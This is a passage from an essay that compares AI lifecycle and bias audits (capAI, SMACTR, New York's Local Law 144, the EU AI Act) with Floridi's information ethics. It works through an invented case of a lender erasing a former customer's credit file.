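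Matthias Holweg, a co-author and professor of operations management at Oxford, told Unibo Magazine that the team began by building the most comprehensive database of AI failures to date. That is a good way to find out which questions to ask, but it does not show that companies that answer them have fewer failures.

### A separate team inside the company

In *capAI*, the people who build and run a system supply all the answers. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, give the leading role to a dedicated audit team within the company. They call their framework SMACTR, after its stages of scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection.

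The auditors first consider the system's intended use and possible social impact, then map the people involved in it. They collect documents about the data and the model, test the system themselves, and weigh the risks against the company's declared principles. The process takes place before launch and can end in a decision to abandon the product. Raji and colleagues describe it as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", which they regard as a virtue in a fast-moving industry.

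Much of the method for auditing AI systems across their lifecycle comes from older industries. Aerospace engineers list the ways a part could fail and the effects of each failure, and makers of medical devices must keep a file on every stage of a product's design. Aviation now has about one accident per two million commercial flights. But regulators, airlines and manufacturers achieved that record together over decades, so it is weak evidence for what one company can do by auditing itself.

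The framework gives developers less opportunity than *capAI* does to assess their own work, but it covers less of the product's life because most of the effort comes before launch. A bank could sensibly use both, with a separate team to check the protocol and repeat some of the tests.

### What happened at AstraZeneca

In *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, Mökander and Floridi (2022) followed the drug company AstraZeneca for 12 months as it prepared for and underwent an audit against ethical principles. The company's main difficulties were getting decentralised departments to apply the same standards, deciding what the audit should cover, communicating the changes to staff and measuring the results. Earlier research had concentrated instead on ways of measuring and displaying a system's performance.

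These findings suggest that a better fairness metric will not help much if half the company doesn't know that the audit exists. But the study covered a single company, in an industry used to regulation and sensitive data, and had no similar company without an audit for comparison. It therefore cannot show whether AstraZeneca's systems became fairer or safer. A companion paper, *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* (Mökander, Sheth and colleagues, 2024), drew lessons from the same company. Three of its five authors worked there, which makes the account better informed but less independent.

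*The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (2024), a broader study, found the same weakness in measuring results. It draws on interviews with 34 people who work in or around such audits in seven countries. The audits followed the stages of a financial audit but tended to lack a robust measure of success, involvement by the people affected and reports to outsiders. Interviews cannot establish how common these faults are, but the interviewees had little reason to exaggerate them.

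The clearest evidence that an audit can change AI systems comes from a test of their outputs. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published error rates for facial analysis software from three named companies. The software made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Raji and Buolamwini (2019) tested the software again in *Actionable Auditing*. All three companies had released new versions within seven months, and error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Software from Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4 and 22.5 per cent for the same group.

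The comparison wasn't controlled, and the companies may have differed in other ways, but the timing and the gap make it likely that the publicity had an effect. The auditors didn't need access to the companies' records, only a good set of photographs and a willingness to name the companies publicly. A confidential lifecycle audit may find the cause of such errors sooner, but it puts less pressure on the company to correct them.

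### New York's yearly test

New York City has tried to make output testing compulsory. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer that relies heavily on software to choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test it for bias at least once a year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If the software selects 30 per cent of men and 24 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 24 ÷ 30 = 0.8. The auditor calculates ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of them, but not for age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a bad result may keep using the software. The law also doesn't require anyone to examine why the employer bought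 the software, how the developers trained it or what happens between tests.

Even this narrow duty has had little visible effect. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Each employer largely decides for itself whether its software plays a big enough part in hiring for the law to apply, so an outsider cannot tell whether an employer with no visible report is exempt or breaking the law.

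The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. City officials had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Many employers apparently never ran or published a yearly test, so the law's failures do not show that such tests are useless. The failures do suggest that a wider audit would fail in the same way if companies could decide it did not apply to them and officials rarely checked.

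### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires something closer to a lifecycle audit. The uses it classes as high-risk include sorting job applications and scoring people's credit, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data and documentation. The provider must also monitor the system afterwards.

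For most of these uses, providers assess their own systems. Outside assessors, called notified bodies, have a role mainly in biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. The European Commission's *Article 43* lets it extend outside assessment to the other listed uses, but it must consider how well self-assessment prevents harm. Any substantial change to a system requires a new assessment. Changes that the provider of a learning system planned and documented in advance do not count as substantial.

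In December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready:

| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

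Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank that starts using its loan software in November 2027 may never have to assess it, as long as the design stays the same. This exemption makes less sense for a model that can perform worse as its surroundings change than for a machine whose behaviour depends only on its design.

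The standards are still late. A provider that follows a "harmonised" standard, meaning one the EU has recognised, can presume that it complies with the corresponding part of the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, an overview its research service updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, EN 18286 on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. In November, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency about how the standards bodies develop the standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

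Many companies already use ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023 for managing AI within an organisation. Outside bodies can certify a company against it, but certification does not give the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard gives. Both this standard and EN 18286 concern how a company organises its work, so they belong to the governance audit in the three-level scheme. A company can satisfy either without anyone deciding how many creditworthy applicants its software may refuse.

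In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the amendment did not fix this. She writes that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". The delay also postpones the evidence that could settle whether she is right, because nobody can compare the costs and benefits of the assessments until companies have to carry them out.

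### Vague norms and friendly auditors

A common complaint is that the principles behind these audits are too vague for any system to fail them. Raji and colleagues cite a count of at least 63 sets of AI principles and acknowledge that critics have found them vague, but argue that principles can still guide an audit until better standards exist. *capAI* goes further by turning principles into items that someone has to document. It also warns against "ethics shopping", the practice of picking whichever principles justify what a company already does.

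Under item 1 of the protocol, the organisation defines its values, and under item 7 it assesses the system against them, so a company with undemanding values will find them easy to meet. The law sets a minimum for high-risk systems, whatever values the company chooses. For other systems, publishing the values at least lets outsiders criticise them.

Independence is a harder problem because it conflicts with access. Outside auditors often see only a system's outputs, since companies protect their training data and unfinished models as trade secrets. Employees can see everything, but the company pays their salaries. *capAI* requires any auditor to be independent of day-to-day management, and accepts a separate department of the same company. Yet it assigns all 40 of its items to people responsible for the system or for AI in general, 15 of them to the project manager. A completed protocol is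 therefore a self-assessment until somebody else checks it.

Raji and colleagues answer that internal and external audits complement each other, because insiders can produce documents for outsiders to examine later. This works if the outsiders have a right to the documents and a reason to examine them. In New York, the Comptroller's auditors found far more than city officials had at the same 32 companies, so the findings also depend on who examines the companies and how thoroughly.

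Checklists can encourage box-ticking. To reduce this risk, Raji and colleagues would avoid yes/no questions and have engineers describe how they assessed a risk. *capAI* does this in part. Its items are statements that a manager can confirm, but most require a supporting description or document. A description is harder to fake than a tick, though a manager with a deadline can still fake one quickly. An auditor who suspects this can pick one answer, such as the bank's claim to have tested its software on protected attributes, and ask the data scientist to run the test again.

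## Where information ethics and lifecycle audits part

An auditor can rerun a test to learn how the bank's software treats applicants, but the test does not settle whether a customer's file still matters once nobody needs it, which is a question for a moral theory. Floridi helped develop both information ethics and lifecycle audits, but neither he nor his critics appear to have compared the two directly. The comparison here uses a single invented case.

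### A lender clears its records

A lender starts using software to score loan applicants in 2019 and retires it in 2026. The lender also offers to erase the records of any former customer who asks, and Elena, a former customer, requests this. In 2020 she fell ill and missed four payments on a joint loan with Marc, then her husband, though the couple later repaid everything. Her file contains her name, address, income, payments and credit score, along with the label "unreliable", which the software attached in 2020.

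Four of the seven components in Floridi's model are enough to describe the erasure. The agent is the lender, since organisations can be agents, and the action is the command that deletes the file. The infosphere includes the lender's other records, its backups and the companies that have received Elena's score. The receivers are the file itself and everyone affected by its deletion.

| Receiver | Loss | Gain |
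|---|---|---|
| The file | Its existence | None |
| Elena | Proof that she repaid the loan | Freedom from a record that others could use or leak |
| Marc | Proof of his own payments | The same protection for his details |
| The lender | Evidence it may need if someone complains | Less to lose in a break-in |
| Later applicants | A case that could help to show whether the software was unfair to people who fell ill | None |

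An auditor would start with the software and the lender's procedures. The questions below follow the topics in the last two stages of *capAI*, but their details are specific to this case.

For operation:

- Did the lender monitor the error rates as it had planned, and who acted when they rose?
- Who approved each update, and after which tests?
- Could a refused applicant complain, and what happened next?

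For retirement, apart from who or what still uses the old model and its scores:

- Where are the copies of Elena's file, including those on backups and with contractors?
- Which records must the lender keep by law, and is hers among them?

An auditor who searches for copies may find Elena's file on a forgotten backup, which nobody would discover just by listing receivers. But a list of receivers would include Marc, whom the auditor could easily miss because he has not asked the lender for anything.

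### The file and the software have different lives

Floridi's life cycle of information applies to Elena's file, and an audit's lifecycle applies to the software. The two cycles overlap, but they begin and end at different times.

| Year | Elena's file | The scoring software |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | The lender creates it when she opens an account | Does not exist |
| 2018 | In storage | Design and development |
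| 2019 | The lender uses it to assess the joint loan | Operation begins |
| 2022 | Developers copy it into new training data | The lender updates the model |
| 2026 | The lender erases the main copy | Retirement |
| 2027 | The last backup expires | The lender still has the model in its archive |

Switching off the software would have left Elena's file intact, and erasing the file does not undo its effect on the software, because in 2022 her missed payments helped set the numbers used to assess other people. *Algorithms that forget* (2023) describes trained models as "downstream derivatives" of the personal data in their training sets. The right to erasure in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation comes with little clear guidance on how to carry it out.

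"Machine unlearning" techniques remove the influence of particular data from a trained model, ideally without retraining it from scratch. Floridi (2023), in *Machine Unlearning*, connects them with a "delete culture", in which people who once focused on recording information now also want to make some of it unavailable or inaccessible. If the lender builds its next system from the old model, Elena's data may affect other people's loans long after her file is gone, so somebody has to track the data as well as the product.

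### Six differences

| | Information ethics | Lifecycle audit |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | Entities and the relations among them | An AI system and the organisation behind it |
| Who or what counts as affected | Every informational entity | Mainly the people whom laws and principles protect |
| Time | An action's effects, however far they spread | The stages of a project |
| Standard | The four laws about entropy | Principles, legal duties and the organisation's own values |
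| Responsibility | The source is accountable, but responsible only if it has the right mental states | Particular people answer for particular tasks |
| Result | A moral judgement | Findings, and repairs to make |

In information ethics, the unit of analysis can be as small as the word "unreliable" or as large as the lender's whole archive. An auditor, by contrast, examines a system that somebody owns and runs. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026) accordingly describes Floridi and his colleagues' proposed procedure as a framework for organisational governance. If a clerk had written "unreliable" in a notebook, an auditor of the software would have no reason to read it, though the note could harm Elena just as much.

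Floridi counts the file among the things its erasure affects. The auditor considers Elena and other customers, and perhaps the planet, which the principle of beneficence mentions. The auditor sees the file as evidence or a security risk, and doesn't think anyone has a duty to it.

Floridi's model and lifecycle audits each have an advantage in how they handle time. Suppose another company bought Elena's score in 2021 and refuses to rent her a flat in 2028. Floridi's model counts that refusal as an effect of the original label, whereas an audit of the retired system would probably have ended two years earlier. But Floridi gives no rule for when to stop following effects, and an auditor has to finish. Project stages at least set a date by which someone must check the backups.

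*capAI* aims for systems that are legally compliant, ethically sound and technically robust. European data protection law normally gives the lender a month to respond to Elena, so an auditor can check compliance by comparing the dates of her request and the lender's reply. Nobody can check in this way whether the infosphere is flourishing. The law on erasure still depends on a judgement that people should have some control over their records, and comparing dates cannot show whether that judgement was right.

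The two approaches use "accountable" differently, which can mislead anyone who moves between them. In Floridi's sense, the software may be accountable for labelling Elena, but an auditor wants the name of a person who can explain the label and remove it. In his 2008 replies to critics, Floridi adds that engineers will be responsible for the artificial agents they design "even if they may not be accountable". This fits badly with his usual definition, which makes accountability necessary but not sufficient for responsibility. It also conflicts with what an auditor needs, because the engineers are among the people who must answer for the software.

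Finally, someone applying information ethics might conclude that the erasure was right on balance, although it destroyed something of slight value, while the auditor might write that two backups still contain the file and that the product owner must delete them by 1 March. *Complying with future AI regulations in Europe*, a guide by the law firm CMS, compares *capAI*'s external scorecard to a "health check". The comparison fits the whole audit, which can lead to corrections without settling why the things it protects are valuable, just as a health check can lead to treatment without settling why health is.

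### Is it wrong to delete a file?

Elena's request is a good test of information ethics because the erasure destroys an informational entity in order to protect a person:

1. Every informational entity has a minimal claim to exist.
2. Elena's file is an informational entity.
3. Erasing the file destroys it, which is a form of entropy.
4. The null law forbids causing entropy.
5. The erasure therefore breaks the null law, whatever it does for Elena.

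Step 3 comes from Floridi. In a note to *Information Ethics, its Nature and Scope*, he compares destroying an entity to "erasing" it irrevocably. He defines corruption as the loss of some of an entity's properties, which leaves a different and poorer entity. Removing Elena's name and address from the file would therefore count as entropy too, although it is a standard way to protect privacy.

Capurro objected that the four laws forbid deleting computer viruses and junk email. Floridi replied that Capurro was confusing entropy in information ethics with entropy in communication theory. That reply doesn't address the argument about Elena's file, which uses only Floridi's notion. The better answer is his view that destroying an entity can be a duty, so a stronger claim can override the entity's. In *Understanding Information Ethics*, Floridi goes further and treats some moral evil as unavoidable,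 so the task is to outweigh it with more good.

On this view, the lender does right but causes a small moral loss. The conclusion is consistent, though it is odd to think that the lender has a loss to make up for. Floridi's account of privacy might explain why there is no such loss.

### "You are your information"

*The Ontological Interpretation of Informational Privacy* (Floridi, 2005) begins with four students who share a house. If the walls are thin, the students learn more about one another with less effort, and each has less privacy. Floridi uses "ontological friction" to mean whatever resists the flow of information, such as walls, distance or lack of time. Computers can increase this friction through encryption and passwords, or reduce it, for example by combining data from a supermarket, a bank and a phone company to work out someone's credit rating.

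Friction explains how much privacy people have, but not why privacy matters. One common answer is that breaches of privacy have bad consequences, such as distress or unfair treatment. Floridi objects that, on this view, a society with no privacy might turn out to be better overall. Another answer is that people own their information, but copying someone's file, unlike stealing their car, leaves them with everything they had before.

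Floridi's own answer is that "you are your information", the idea behind his example of the husband who reads his wife's diary. He thinks "my" in "my information" has the same sense as in "my body", so a breach of privacy resembles a kidnapping in which the kidnapper takes a copy of the victim.

If this is right, the lender has been holding a copy of part of Elena, and erasing it ends the lender's power over her. That seems to remove the moral loss. But by the same premise, deleting Elena's information would destroy part of her, since Floridi writes that anything done to your information is done to you. This looks worse than losing only a file.

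Elena's consent solves this problem. Floridi describes the right to privacy as immunity from "unknown, undesired or unintentional changes" in one's identity, and she knows about this change and wants it. But this solution relies on her wishes, so someone who believes in personal autonomy could accept it without thinking that the file is part of her or has any value of its own.

Floridi also allows for "dead personal information", which no longer constitutes the person, much as people lose hair or dead cells without losing part of who they are. If Elena's missed payments are dead in this sense, deleting them removes no part of her. But then the lender was not holding part of her either, so the case for deleting them needs another basis.

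Floridi gives such a reason when he warns against records that "mummify" a person's identity and leave no room to start again. The warning fits Elena well, since the label from 2020 makes companies treat her as the person she was when she was ill. It is the best part of the account, but it depends on how the record affects her life, which brings it close to the appeal to consequences that Floridi wanted to replace.

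The philosopher Herman Tavani raised a different problem, that people can lose privacy without anyone violating it. Suppose a clerk overhears Elena telling a friend about her debts in a café. She has lost some privacy, but the clerk has not wronged her. He would have wronged her if he had opened her file out of curiosity. In 2008 Floridi accepted the distinction and agreed that his theory needed an account of when people can reasonably expect privacy. Such an account would rely on social expectations as well as on what constitutes a person.

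### Which data are Elena's?

Another critic, the legal scholar Dan Burk, pointed out that information ethics does not establish which data constitute a person. Floridi replied that an exact definition may not be possible, and compared the problem to a wave, which people can recognise without knowing which drops belong to it. He then proposed a test based on reversibility. For example, if a function squares a positive number and the result is 9, the original number must have been 3. If negative numbers are also allowed, the original could have been 3 or −3, so the function cannot be reversed with certainty.

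Data about a person can be reversible in a similar sense. If only one customer borrowed 6,200 euros in March 2019 and later missed four payments, those details identify Elena even without her name, whereas the average rate of missed payments among 40,000 customers does not. An auditor could apply the same test to the archived model by trying to recover Elena's details from it. If the attempt succeeds, the lender has not finished erasing her data. The idea of reversibility is therefore useful to an auditor, even one who does not believe that files have intrinsic value.

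The test answers Burk less well, because it finds data about a person rather than data that constitute a person. The lender can identify Elena from her account number, but in 2005 Floridi called bank account numbers mere labels, which can be separated from people without changing who they are.

### Locking the file instead

In *The Right to Be Forgotten*, Floridi considered a real record of debt. In 1998 the Spanish newspaper *La Vanguardia* published a legally required notice about a repossessed property owned by Mario Costeja González and Alicia Vargas Cots. Years later, Google searches for his name still displayed the notice prominently. In May 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union ordered Google to remove the links from searches for his name, but the newspaper could keep the notice online. Anyone who searched for Vargas Cots and the newspaper's name could still find it.

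Floridi, who sat on the council that advised Google about the ruling, distinguishes availability from accessibility. Information is available if it exists somewhere, and accessible if people can find it. Burning a book removes both, while removing a link affects only accessibility. Online, though, the practical result may be much the same. He hopes societies can learn "remembering without recalling", so that the past stays on record without people constantly being reminded of it.

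For Elena, this suggests that the lender could lock the file instead of deleting it. Marc would still have proof of his payments, and auditors could still investigate how the software treated people who fell ill, but no loan officer would see the label again. This is a sensible compromise while anyone has a use for the file, but it is riskier than erasure because a locked file can leak. Floridi mentions a stolen British Ministry of Defence laptop that held the personal details of 600,000 people.

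Floridi prefers to keep past information because of freedom of speech, the public interest and the way a culture deals with its memories. He holds that privacy and free speech can conflict and that no algorithm can settle every case. He does not argue that the notice itself has a claim to exist.

As with the unique database, we can isolate that claim by changing the case. Suppose the file is of no further use to Marc or anyone else, and the lender can seal it at no cost so that nobody will ever read it. Elena doesn't mind whether the lender seals it or deletes it. If the file has even a minimal value of its own, deleting it is a small wrong because sealing it would be better. If you think the two options are equally good, you don't think the file has a claim of its own.

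### The charge of practical irrelevance

Floridi concedes that information ethics is "not immediately useful to solve specific ethical problems", including those of computer ethics. He regards this as unavoidable in any attempt to lay foundations, but replies that the theory provides concepts that guide people in solving such problems. As evidence, he lists subjects to which he thinks people have already applied it fruitfully: the digital commons, the digital divide, telepresence, cheating in games, privacy and environmental issues. He wrote or co-wrote four of the six works he cites.

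The first of these, by Gian Maria Greco and Floridi, concerns the "tragedy of the digital commons". The name comes from the ecologist Garrett Hardin's account of herders who ruin a shared pasture because each gains by adding another animal. People who share a computer network can exhaust its capacity in the same way. Information ethics treats the network as a receiver, so overuse can damage it as well as inconvenience its users. This draws attention to the shared environment, which is easy to forget when each user adds only a little to the load. But the users' own interests already give them a reason to hold back, and the claim that the network matters for its own sake does not determine how much capacity each person may use.

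Brey similarly complained that information ethics offers very little guidance in moral choices. Floridi answered that environmental ethics also starts from general principles and is very helpful in practice. The principle that a species has value in itself can change a decision, for instance by giving a council a reason to move a road to protect a beetle that nobody would miss. To be useful in the same way, information ethics needs cases in which the minimal value of a lifeless thing changes what people ought to do. Elena's file is such a case only if one thinks the lender should seal it.

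The theory is more useful earlier, when someone is still working out what a decision will affect. It draws attention to Marc and gives the lender a reason to ask what happened to the copies and the model. Floridi may mean little more than this when he talks about guiding problem-solving. In his reply to the critic John Barker, he says that judging what is better or worse requires practical wisdom rather than a pocket calculator, so he does not expect the four laws to settle cases on their own. That is reasonable, but a list of receivers also helps people who reject the four laws.

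### Do the later principles need the early theory?

Floridi's texts mostly support the view that his work on AI audits does not depend on information ethics, though it could be read as an application of it. He and his co-authors drew the five principles for AI mainly from earlier documents and medical ethics, not from the four laws of information ethics. *capAI* takes its standards from European law and the values of the organisation under review, so a company can complete it without taking a view on whether stones or databases have moral worth.

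The same is true of his recent work on deletion, where one might most expect the early theory to return. In *Supporting Trustworthy AI Through Machine Unlearning* (2024), Hine, Novelli and colleagues, including Floridi, argue that unlearning can support the five AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. They warn that unlearning also carries ethical risks, but they base their case for it on principles that governments have already adopted.

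Floridi can connect information ethics to lifecycle audits, because *Information Ethics, its Nature and Scope* allows people to adopt other levels of abstraction for "more human-centred values". On that reading, an audit is a practical code for one field, and information ethics is the general theory behind it. This makes the two compatible, but the connection is weak, because a follower of Kant or Bentham could give *capAI* a foundation just as easily. Floridi began his theory because he doubted that such older foundations would be adequate for computer ethics.

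Some ideas carry over. Floridi still uses the conditions for agency from 2004 and calls the setting of digital life the infosphere. Privacy is the strongest link. In a later text on digital ethics, Floridi repeats that "my data" resembles "my hand" rather than "my car", and argues that privacy protection should rest directly on human dignity. This gives Elena a strong claim to the erasure, but her claim comes from the dignity of persons, which Kant already recognised, not from the minimal worth she shares with her file.
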